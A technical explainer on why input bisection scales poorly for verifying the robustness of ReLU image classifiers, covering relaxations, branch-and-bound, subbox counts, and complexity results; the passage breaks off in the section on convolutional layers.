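# Why halving input ranges fails to verify image classifiers

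## Robustness queries, bounds and the two ways to split

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network for every input in some region, while testing covers only a sample. For image classifiers, the usual statement is robustness, which means that small changes to a picture don't change its label. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains that researchers settle for robustness because nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture show a dog, but "the label does not change near this picture" has an exact form.

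A region of inputs contains far too many points to try one by one, so a verifier computes a bound on the network's output over the whole region. Often the bound is too loose to be conclusive, so the verifier splits the region into parts and bounds each part separately. Early methods split the range of one input at a time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) repeats the usual criticism that the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules the method out for images, and that splitting on the network's internal units scales better.

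### Networks, boxes and margins

A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. The last layer normally has no ReLU. It produces one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Because each ReLU either keeps its input or outputs 0, the network is piecewise linear. This means the input space divides into polyhedra, and on each one the network is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector).

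An input coordinate is one number fed to the network. MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 input coordinates. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, and therefore 3,072 input coordinates. The ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system on unmanned aircraft, each have only five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), five outputs and 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made them a standard test case.

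The region is normally an L-infinity ball, the set of all inputs in which every coordinate differs from a given input by at most ε. Despite the name, it is a box with edges of length 2ε. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) classes it as a hyperrectangle with the same radius in every direction. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive that number divided by 255, so some papers write ε as a decimal, such as 0.1 (25.5 brightness steps), and others as a fraction, such as 8/255 (about 0.031).

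A robustness query asks whether the network gives the same label to every input in the ball. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If its minimum over the box is positive, the correct label outscores that rival everywhere in the box; if the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. With ten labels, all nine margins must stay positive. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the subtraction is reversed.) The subtraction is linear, so a verifier can append it to the network as one more layer and study a network with a single output. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

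### Bounding the output

The exact minimum is hard to find, but a proof does not need it. Any lower bound above zero will do.

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get one. Take a neuron in the first layer with weights w₁, …, w_d and constant b, and let the ball have centre a. As coordinate i moves across its range, the term wᵢxᵢ moves by at most ε|wᵢ| either way, so the weighted sum lies between

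w·a + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) and w·a + b + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

For a single neuron these limits are exact, because all coordinates can take their worst-case values at once. If the limits are l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The next layer repeats the calculation with these new ranges. Its lower limit uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight.

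From the second layer on, the limits become loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently, when they all depend on the same inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). Its output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5. Interval arithmetic places both sums in [−4, 4], so a and b lie in [0, 4] and y lies in [−8, 0], which is too loose to prove the property. But the two sums are negatives of each other, so a and b are never both positive. The output therefore equals −|x₁ + x₂|, its minimum is −4, and the property holds.

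A better bound keeps track of how a neuron's output depends on its input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is the identity on the whole range, and if u ≤ 0 it is constantly zero. Both are linear and need no approximation. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, whose input can have either sign within the region according to the computed bounds. For these, Ehlers's verifier Planet (2017) replaced the bent graph of the ReLU by three linear constraints:

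- output ≥ 0,
- output ≥ z,
- output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u], so verification papers call this the triangle relaxation.

The relaxation gap is the largest distance between the ReLU and this upper line. To the left of zero, the ReLU is flat and the line rises, so the distance grows as z increases. To the right, the distance is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z, which simplifies to −l(u − z)/(u − l) and shrinks as z increases. The largest distance is therefore at z = 0, and it equals −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the gap is 0.5. For l = −1 and u = 0.1, it is only about 0.09, because the neuron's input can barely exceed zero. The cruder relaxation in Reluplex caps the output at u, so with l = −1 and u = 1 it can be wrong by as much as 1.

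Once triangles replace all the unstable ReLUs, every constraint is linear, and a linear-programming solver can find the exact minimum margin of the relaxed problem. The solver needs l and u for each hidden neuron, so the verifier first computes these bounds layer by layer, working forward through the network. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so its minimum is never above the true one, and a positive minimum proves robustness. A negative minimum may come from a real counterexample or only from the slack in the triangles. To check, the verifier runs the real network on the input that the solver returns.

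In the toy network the two upper lines are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, and the property follows without any splitting. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which must be an error, because the input (2, 2) gives y = −4.) This rarely works in larger networks, where errors from hundreds of triangles pass through the later weights and accumulate. The final bound can then be well below zero even for a query that is true.

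### The branch-and-bound loop

The verifier then uses a procedure called branch-and-bound, as most modern verifiers do according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). The program keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a part from the list and splits it in two. For each half, it computes a lower bound on the margin and runs the network on one or more inputs from that half. If the lower bound is positive, the half contains no counterexample and the program discards it, which is called pruning. If a run produces a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and the program stops. A half with neither result goes back on the list. When the list is empty, the discarded parts together cover the original problem, so the property holds.

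Using interval arithmetic alone, the verifier needs only a short run on the toy network. The whole box gives y ≥ −8, which is too low, so the verifier halves the range of x₁. In the half with x₁ between 0 and 2, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 4], so a ≤ 4, b ≤ 2 and y ≥ −6. This bound is still below −5, and by symmetry the other half does no better. The verifier then halves the range of x₂ in both halves. All four quarters give y ≥ −4, so it prunes them and finishes. Each quarter has split depth 2, the number of splits between it and the original problem. Had the claim been y > −3, evaluating the network at the corner (2, 2) would have refuted it before any splitting.

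The loop does not specify which part to take next, how to split it or how to bound the halves. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are both instances of the loop with particular choices for these three steps, although their inventors had described them in the quite different language of satisfiability solvers.

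### Input bisection and activation splitting

Input bisection splits a box into two subboxes by halving the range of one input coordinate. Activation splitting leaves the input ranges unchanged and splits on one ReLU neuron, requiring its input z to be non-positive in one part and non-negative in the other.

| | Input bisection | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier picks | a coordinate xᵢ with range [lᵢ, uᵢ] | an unstable neuron with input z |
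| One part adds | xᵢ ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 | z ≤ 0, so the neuron's output is 0 |
| The other part adds | xᵢ ≥ (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 | z ≥ 0, so the neuron's output is z |
| Each part is | a smaller box | the old region with one more constraint |
| Number of candidates | one per input coordinate | one per unstable neuron |

With either split, the two parts together cover the whole problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains why this holds for activations. The two assumptions cover every value the ReLU's input can take, so proving both parts proves the whole. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) compare the two splits using their own tools, ReluVal, which bisects inputs, and its successor Neurify, which splits activations.

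Bunel and colleagues list several advantages of input bisection. It is simple to program. It never produces a part that contains no inputs, whereas splitting on neurons can do so when several assumptions contradict each other. A narrower input range can also tighten the bounds in every layer, while an assumption about one neuron may not tighten those in earlier layers. The simplest rule for choosing a coordinate is to halve the longest edge of the box. In an L-infinity ball all edges start out equal, so this rule halves every coordinate once before halving any of them again. A more careful rule tries each coordinate in turn, quickly estimates the bound on both halves, and picks the coordinate whose worse half has the best bound. The computation this requires grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks inside control systems, describes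 essentially the same two rules.

Activation splitting needs a more capable bounding method than input splitting does. A subbox is still a box, so interval arithmetic applies to it as before. The condition z ≤ 0 constrains a combination of inputs, which plain interval arithmetic cannot represent but a linear program can include as another inequality. In the toy network, if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then b = 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and the bound is the same. Two parts suffice here where bisection needed four, though the comparison is hardly fair because linear programming verified this network without any splits.

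Splitting on neurons is also guaranteed to finish, while input bisection is not. Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network reduces to one affine map, for which linear programming is exact. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N such sign patterns, which is a huge but finite number. The error of input bisection shrinks as the boxes get narrower, so it eventually settles any query whose minimum is clearly above or below zero, but if the minimum is exactly zero, it can run forever unless the program stops at some tolerance.

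### The worst case

Both kinds of split face a general obstacle. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. All known complete verification methods need exponential time in the worst case.

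*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that its coordinates have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, since linear programming can then check quickly whether a matching input exists. To prove NP-hardness, they encode 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list of three-part clauses is true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a small piece of the network computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Other pieces count the satisfied clauses. Some input produces all the required zeros and the full count exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could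 also solve 3SAT quickly.

In their proof, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs. The algorithm behind that result enumerates activation patterns, so the result doesn't guarantee polynomial time for input bisection. The problem can also be hard with few inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with four inputs between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, using depth where the 3SAT construction uses width.

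All of this applies to the hardest possible queries. Splitting one neuron often makes others stable, and those don't need to be split. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that they had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

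## How the number of subboxes grows with the number of inputs

Suppose a verifier halves the range of every input coordinate once. Splitting the first coordinate gives two subboxes. To halve the second, the verifier has to split both of them, which gives four, and splitting the third gives eight. After n coordinates, the split depth is n and there are 2^n subboxes. That is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, about 10^236 for an MNIST image and about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image.

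Halving each range once may still leave the bounds too loose. If the verifier cuts each of the n input ranges into N equal pieces, each subbox combines one piece from every coordinate, so there are N^n subboxes. When N is a power of two, bisection produces these subboxes by halving each coordinate log₂ N times, and the split depth is n·log₂ N.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates (n) | 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
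| Depth, two pieces per coordinate | 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Subboxes, two pieces per coordinate | 32 | about 10^236 | about 10^925 |
| Depth, eight pieces per coordinate | 15 | 2,352 | 9,216 |
| Subboxes, eight pieces per coordinate | 32,768 | about 10^708 | about 10^2774 |

These counts are calculated from the number of inputs, not measured, and they include only the final subboxes. The program also bounds the larger boxes it cut them from, but this at most doubles the work, because a binary tree that ends in B boxes contains 2B − 1 boxes altogether. A machine that had bounded a billion boxes a second since the Big Bang would by now have finished about 4 × 10^26, enough to cover the final subboxes from halving 88 pixels once each.

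### ReluVal's convergence bound

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ReluVal, proves that bisection works if the pieces are small enough. The proof uses Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the computed output interval is at most L times as wide as the input box, for some constant L. (The width w of a box is the length of its longest edge.) Every finite ReLU network has such a constant, because a ReLU never widens an interval and a weighted sum multiplies the width by at most the sum of the absolute weights.

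Now cut each coordinate's range into N equal pieces. On any one subbox, the computed output interval is at most L·w/N wide, where w is the width of the original box. That interval contains at least one value that the network really produces, so it can extend past the true output range by at most L·w/N at either end. Taking the union over all the subboxes, the total excess width is at most

2L·w/N.

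Doubling N therefore halves the guaranteed error, and a large enough N makes the error as small as anyone likes.

Splitting the range of each of the n inputs into N pieces produces N^n subboxes, because covering the whole box requires every combination of pieces. Wang and colleagues describe the step as splitting the input into "N smaller pieces", which could wrongly suggest that N times the work gives N times the accuracy. The formula printed in the paper takes the union over only N boxes. The first combines the first piece of every coordinate, the second combines the second pieces, and so on, so these boxes lie along the diagonal of the original box and leave the rest of it uncovered.

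Taken literally, the formula can prove false statements. Consider a network that computes y = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is −|x₁ − x₂|, with both inputs between −2 and 2. With N = 4, each diagonal box has edges of length 1, so x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 1 inside it. Interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −2 on all four boxes, but the network outputs −4 at (2, −2), which lies outside them. This looks like only a slip of notation. The formula's bound does hold for the full grid, and ReluVal keeps both halves of every box it splits, so its proofs cover the whole region.

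If the true minimum of the margin is μ > 0, verification succeeds whenever L·w/N is smaller than μ. Any N above L·w/μ is therefore enough, which means roughly (L·w/μ)^n subboxes always suffice. L also depends on n, because it includes the sum of a first-layer neuron's absolute weights, which has 784 terms for MNIST but only five for ACAS Xu.

The formula gives a sufficient number of subboxes, but far fewer may be enough. In the toy network from the previous section, each of the two layers at most doubles the width of an interval, so L = 4. The box has width 4, and the true minimum lies 1 above the value to be excluded. The guarantee therefore requires N = 17, or 289 subboxes, but bisection finished with four. So ReluVal's bound alone doesn't show that images need N^n subboxes.

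### Trees that split only where they must

Unlike a grid, which splits everywhere, a branch-and-bound program stops splitting a box once it can prune it. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use the same idea to map an aircraft controller's possible behavior. They start with one cell that covers all inputs and use a verifier to find which actions the network might choose inside it. They split a cell only if there is more than one such action and the cell is still above a minimum size. One reason they give is that the computation needed for a uniform partition rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

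However, their method shows how easily a factor of 2^n can return. One of its two splitting rules halves a cell along every dimension at once, which produces 2^n children. The other first runs the network at the cell's 2^n corners, because the call to the verifier is unnecessary if two corners produce different actions. With five inputs, that takes 32 quick runs, but a box over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 2^784 corners, which is too many to evaluate.

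ReluVal splits one coordinate at a time and reduces the number of splits in two ways. First, it bounds the gradient of the output and halves the coordinate with the largest product of gradient bound and range. Second, if the partial derivative for a coordinate has the same sign throughout the box, the extreme outputs occur at the ends of that coordinate's range, so the program checks the two ends and never splits the coordinate, which removes it from the exponent in the number of subboxes. The resulting trees are often lopsided. Wang and colleagues found that a few processor threads kept refining their boxes while most others sat idle, so they had to write a scheduler that moves work from the deep parts of the tree to idle threads.

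A query can take little computation even if its tree is 784 splits deep, because the tree may be lopsided. If the verifier can prune one of the two halves after every split, it can halve all 784 pixels along a single path and end with 785 subboxes. A full tree of the same depth has about 10^236.

A verifier cannot refine the whole region deeply with few subboxes. Each split halves the volume of a box, so a subbox at depth k contains a fraction 2^−k of the original volume. The final subboxes fill the original box, so their fractions add up to 1. If there are B of them, the largest holds at least 1/B of the volume, so its depth is at most log₂ B. For a trillion subboxes, log₂ B is about 39.9, so at least one subbox has depth 39 or less. In that subbox, the verifier has halved the ranges of at most 39 pixels, and at least 745 of the 784 still have their full range. For CIFAR-10, at least 3,033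 of the 3,072 inputs do.

The same sum shows that subboxes like this one make up nearly the whole region, not just an easy part that the verifier was right to prune early. A subbox at depth 60 or more holds at most 2^−60 of the volume, so a trillion of them hold less than a millionth. At least 99.9999% of the original box therefore lies in subboxes where 725 or more pixels still have their full range.

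Even this doesn't prove that the verifier fails, because volume is a poor measure of difficulty. The margin may be comfortably positive over most of the region, so that a crude bound is good enough there, and the verifier can then spend its splits on a small part where the margin is tight. A true lower bound needs a further condition, which concerns the bounding method: if the method cannot prove any subbox that took fewer than k halvings, then verifying a true property takes at least 2^k subboxes. The reason is again volume. Every final subbox has depth k or more, holds at most 2^−k of the region, and together they must fill it. (If the property is false, the program can stop at the first counterexample, and no such bound applies.)

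If the condition holds only for a fraction s of the region's volume, so that inputs there belong to no provable subbox with fewer than k halvings, the verifier still needs at least s·2^k subboxes. For k = 100, even a billionth of the volume is enough to require about 10^21 subboxes. But a single input that needs k halvings requires only k + 1 subboxes, as in the lopsided tree above.

It isn't hard to build a network for which the condition holds with k = n. Let every input range from −1 to 1, and let the network compute

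y = −(|x₁| + … + |x_n|),

with two hidden neurons, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), for each coordinate. The true minimum is −n. Interval arithmetic gives −2n, because it allows both neurons of a pair to equal 1 at the same time. Halving a coordinate at zero switches off one neuron of its pair and raises the bound by 1. Halving the same coordinate again raises it by at most ½. To prove that y > −n − ½, the bound has to rise by more than n − ½, so every subbox needs at least n halvings, and bisection with interval arithmetic uses exactly 2^n subboxes.

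With 784 inputs, that is 10^236 subboxes. The triangle relaxation needs no splitting for the same query, because the two upper lines for each pair add up to 1, which makes the relaxed minimum −n. The value of k therefore depends on the bounding method as much as on the network. For a trained classifier, it depends on how far halving one pixel's range raises the bound.

### Limits that hold for every algorithm

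An algorithm that neither bisects inputs nor enumerates signs might avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n. NP-completeness makes a fast algorithm for all networks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one whose running time is some function of n, possibly an enormous one, multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. For small n, such an algorithm would handle networks of any size. Complexity theorists call problems with this kind of algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. A less attractive possibility is a running time like S^n, where S is the size of the problem's description. This is also polynomial for any fixed n, but the degree of the polynomial rises with each additional input.

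*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) left open whether the exponent on the network's size S has to grow with the number of inputs n in one of the simplest verification problems, for networks with a single hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a network ever produces a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to n, which means that no algorithm is expected to avoid this growth. The paper also proves a stronger result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v), where the exponent grows more slowly than v. Under this assumption, no algorithm decides the question in time ρ(n)·S^o(n) for any function ρ, so the exponent on S has to grow at least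 in proportion to n.

The proof encodes a problem about graphs. Each node of a graph has one of n colours, and the task is to find n nodes, one of each colour, such that every two of them share an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value represents the chosen node. Froese and colleagues label the nodes with whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, so that the sum of two nodes' labels identifies the pair. For each colour, a few ReLUs compute a function that is zero almost everywhere and rises in a narrow spike to 1 at the labels of that colour's nodes. For each pair of colours, other ReLUs add the two inputs and produce a spike wherever the sum matches the labels of two nodes that share an edge.

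The network adds up the n colour functions and the n(n − 1)/2 pair functions. If the graph contains the required set of nodes, the output reaches n + n(n − 1)/2 at the matching input. If it doesn't, then for every input at least one function is zero, and the output is at least 1 lower. A verifier that distinguishes these cases therefore solves the graph problem, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that this takes a running time with an exponent proportional to n.

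The result also holds when the inputs are restricted to a box, as in a robustness query. Froese and colleagues place the hard instances in a box where every coordinate runs from 0 to M. Rescaling the first layer's weights and adjusting its constants turns this box into an L-infinity ball of any radius.

The zonotopes in the title give the same problem a geometric form. A zonotope is the shape made by adding line segments. Two segments in the plane give a parallelogram, and three usually give a hexagon. In a one-hidden-layer network without constants, the neurons with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The network has a positive output somewhere exactly when the first zonotope isn't contained in the second. Checking containment is therefore as hard as checking the network, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of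 inputs. This matters in robotics and control, where engineers use zonotopes to describe sets of reachable states.

A known algorithm comes close to this lower bound. With n inputs, the m neurons of a first hidden layer cut the input space into at most about m^n regions, and each further hidden layer can multiply that number by m^n. Froese and colleagues list all the regions and solve linear programs on each, which takes time m^(hn) multiplied by a polynomial in S for a network with h hidden layers. They call the method essentially optimal, which is true of how the exponent grows but doesn't show that the method is practical. For ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, m^(hn) is 50^30, or about 10^51. For the MNIST network on which Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, it is about 10^4248, far more than the 2^1024 possible sign patterns of the network's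 ReLUs.

The theorem applies to every algorithm that always gives the right answer, whether it splits inputs, neurons or both, so it is no reason to prefer one kind of split. Input bisection does fairly well on the networks in the proof. Adding up the weights gives an L of at most 32 times the number of nodes and edges in the graph, and the box has sides of length |V|³, where |V| is the number of nodes. By ReluVal's argument, an N polynomial in the size of the graph is then large enough, so N^n subboxes are enough. Like the lower bound, this count has an exponent proportional to n, but with a larger constant.

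That calculation assumes that L is moderate, which holds for these shallow networks but can fail for deep ones. Froese and colleagues also prove that the positivity problem is NP-hard with a single input if the depth is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification with a single input between 0 and 1 is NP-complete even when each layer has only four neurons. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its difficulty is still unknown for widths two and three over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

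Their construction packs all the true-or-false variables of a 3SAT problem into one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Later layers read off the digits and check the clauses. With v variables, two such numbers can be as close as 2·4^−v, so with 100 variables a verifier may have to halve the single input about 200 times to separate them. The part of the network that checks the clauses can also magnify small differences by a factor that is exponential in the number of variables times the number of clauses. In the count N^n, n is therefore 1 but N is extremely large, so having few inputs does not by itself keep the number of subboxes small.

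All these proofs use networks designed to be difficult, with weights that fit together exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard when a little noise is added to the weights. An adversary picks the network, then random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, shifts each weight and constant. The network encodes a 3SAT problem in which either all clauses can be true together or at most nine-tenths of them can, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The gap between the cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, while the combined effect of the noise grows more slowly, so the noise almost never changes the correct answer.

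Therefore, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network with such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and at most three inputs per neuron, although the number of network inputs grows with the size of the formula. The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are usually hard to verify.

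## What halving one pixel does to the output bound

The number of subboxes a verifier needs depends on how many halvings it takes to make a subbox provable, which depends on how much each halving raises the lower bound. This increase is easiest to calculate for a network whose output is a linear function w·x of its n inputs.

In an L-infinity ball, every input has a range of length 2ε, so coordinate i contributes 2ε|wᵢ| to the width of the output range. The total width is 2ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|). Halving coordinate j cuts its contribution from 2ε|w_j| to ε|w_j|, which narrows the output range by the fraction

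|w_j| / 2(|w₁| + … + |w_n|).

If all the weights have the same size, halving the range of one of n inputs narrows the output range by a fraction 1/(2n). That is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 0.064% for MNIST and 0.016% for CIFAR-10.

Halving one input's range doesn't improve the lower bound a verifier can prove for a linear function. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, with every input between −1 and 1, so that f runs from −5 to 5. In the half with x₁ ≥ 0, f runs from −4 to 5. In the half with x₁ ≤ 0, it runs from −5 to 4. No method can raise the lower bound on this second half, because it contains the corner where every input is −1 and f equals −5. A proof has to cover both halves, so the overall lower bound is still −5. The same thing happens with every linear function, because some corner of the box attains the minimum, and one of the two halves contains that corner whichever input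 the verifier halves.

Splitting can therefore raise the worse bound only if the original bound was too low. Plain interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent, so it can give a bound that is too low even for a linear network. ReluVal avoids this error by tracking each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs, which Wang and colleagues note is exact for networks with only linear layers. With such a method, all the error comes from unstable neurons, and halving a pixel helps only to the extent that it shrinks their relaxation gaps.

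Halving one pixel's range may not tighten the output bound at all. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, dividing the input region never makes the linear-programming bound worse, but they point out that a badly chosen division can leave it unchanged.

### One unstable neuron

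Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron, with n weights of equal size and a range from −1 to 1. Its relaxation gap is 0.5. Halving one coordinate moves one end of the range by 1/n, so z runs from −1 to 1 − 1/n in one half and from −1 + 1/n to 1 in the other. Putting either pair of limits into the formula −ul/(u − l) gives a gap of

(n − 1)/(2n − 1),

which is smaller than 0.5 by the fraction 1/(2n − 1). With five inputs, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.444. With 784 inputs, it falls to 0.4997, a reduction of 0.064%.

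Halving more pixels shrinks the gap slowly. For a range of a given width, the gap is largest when the range is centered on zero, and it then equals a quarter of the width. After a verifier has halved 20 different pixels of an MNIST image, it has about a million subboxes. In each of them, the width of z's range has fallen from 2 to 2 − 20/784, and the largest gap in any subbox is about 1.3% below the original. With five inputs, 20 halvings can halve every range four times, which leaves z's range only 0.125 wide and the gap at most 0.031.

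| | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with equal weights | 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Narrowing of a linear range after one halving | 10% | 0.064% | 0.016% |
| Reduction in the gap after one halving | 11% | 0.064% | 0.016% |
| Reduction in the gap after 20 halvings, in the worst subbox | 94% | 1.3% | 0.33% |

Halving the same pixel repeatedly is no better. Fixing a pixel at one exact value would remove only that pixel's contribution, which is 1/784 of the width, or 0.13%. For ε = 0.1, a pixel can take about 51 different brightness values, so the verifier would need about 51 subboxes to get this reduction.

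A small network turns these gaps directly into an output bound. Let z be the average of n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

y = z + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z).

The output y is always 0, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). But the triangle relaxation lets the subtracted neuron take values up to its upper line, which at z = 0 is above the ReLU by the full relaxation gap of 0.5, so the lower bound on y is −0.5. The term z adds no error, because z is at least −1 and the network can compute it as ReLU(z + 1) − 1, using a neuron that is always stable.

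Now let the claim be that y > −0.45, which is true with plenty of room. With five inputs, the verifier needs one split, because both halves have a bound of −0.444. With 784 inputs, every halving moves one end of z's range by at most 1/784. For a given total movement, the gap is smallest if all of it happens at the same end, and after k halvings it is then

(1 − k/784)/(2 − k/784).

This first drops below 0.45 at k = 143, so no subbox with fewer than 143 halvings is provable. By the volume argument of the previous section, the verifier needs at least 2^143 subboxes (about 10^43) whichever pixels it halves, while the query with five inputs needs two.

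These examples have zero in the middle of the neuron's range, which favors bisection. If z instead runs from −1 to 0.1, again with 784 equal weights, the gap is about 0.09. Halving a pixel reduces it by 0.64% in the half where the upper limit falls, but by only 0.006% in the half where the lower limit rises. In general, the two reductions are about |l|/u and u/|l| times 1/(2n). The smaller of the two is never more than about 1/(2n), which it reaches when the range is centered on zero.

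Bisection helps less with ReluVal's own treatment of unstable neurons. For an unstable first-layer neuron, ReluVal replaces the formula with the interval from 0 to u. In the half where the lower limit rises and u stays the same, this interval doesn't change, so the split doesn't help there until the neuron becomes stable.

### Many neurons and many layers

In a fully connected layer, every pixel feeds every neuron, so one halving shrinks many gaps at once, but this doesn't make the relative gain larger. Anderson and colleagues bound the total error for a network with one hidden layer by adding up the gaps. Their bound is for a maximization problem. For a minimum margin, it becomes the sum of |c_k| times the gap of neuron k, over all neurons with a negative output weight c_k. Only these neurons count, because the relaxed problem lowers the margin by raising them to their upper lines.

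The relaxed minimum can be lower than the real minimum by at most this sum of weighted gaps, even if the two problems have different worst inputs, because the sum limits how far the relaxed output can fall below the real one at any given input. They derive the sum by assuming that the worst inputs are the same, which they expect to be roughly true in practice, but the limit holds without that assumption. If all the neurons have equal-sized input weights and centered ranges, halving one MNIST pixel's range reduces every term, and therefore the sum, by 0.064%.

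In deeper networks, tighter limits in one layer also tighten those in the next, but the combined gain is capped for any depth and any relaxation. Let E be the distance between the original lower bound and the true minimum, and consider the path of splits that always keeps the half containing the input where the network reaches that minimum. The lower bound on this path can never rise above the true minimum, so all the halvings along it raise the bound by at most E in total. If the verifier halves each of the n coordinates once, the average gain per halving is at most E/n. That is 20% of E for five coordinates, 0.13% for 784 and 0.033% for 3,072.

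The same cap applies to a tighter relaxation that Anderson and colleagues also study, based on semidefinite programming. This relaxation puts the products of all pairs of variables into one matrix. For a real input to the network, the matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The relaxation drops this requirement to make the problem solvable. They define a measure of how far the solution is from rank 1 and prove that this measure is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared edge lengths of the box.

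Halving one of n equal edges reduces its square to a quarter, so the sum of squares falls by a fraction 3/(4n). This is 15% for five inputs, 0.096% for 784 and 0.024% for 3,072. The paper also shows that equal pieces are the best way to divide a single coordinate by this measure, but even infinitely many pieces would remove only 1/n of the sum. These percentages don't directly give the improvement in the output bound, because they describe a limit on the measure, and a measure of zero is necessary for an exact solution but doesn't guarantee one.

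The E/n cap applies to the average over all coordinates. If a few pixels cause most of the error, a verifier that finds them could reduce the error much more with its first splits.

### Convolutional layers

Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small square of the image, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at many positions. The larger MNIST network of Bunel and colleagues begins with 16 filters of 4 × 4 pixels, which move across the image in steps of two pixels. This gives 14 × 14 positions for each filter and 3,136 neurons in total.

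A pixel away from the border lies in four of these squares and therefore reaches 64 neurons. A pixel on an edge reaches 32, and one in a corner reaches 16. Each neuron has only 16 inputs. If their weights have equal size, halving the pixel's range narrows each neuron's range by 1/32, and a gap centered on zero shrinks by 3.2%. This is about 50 times the effect in a fully connected layer.

The other 3,072 neurons don't change at all. Averaged over the whole layer, the ranges narrow by

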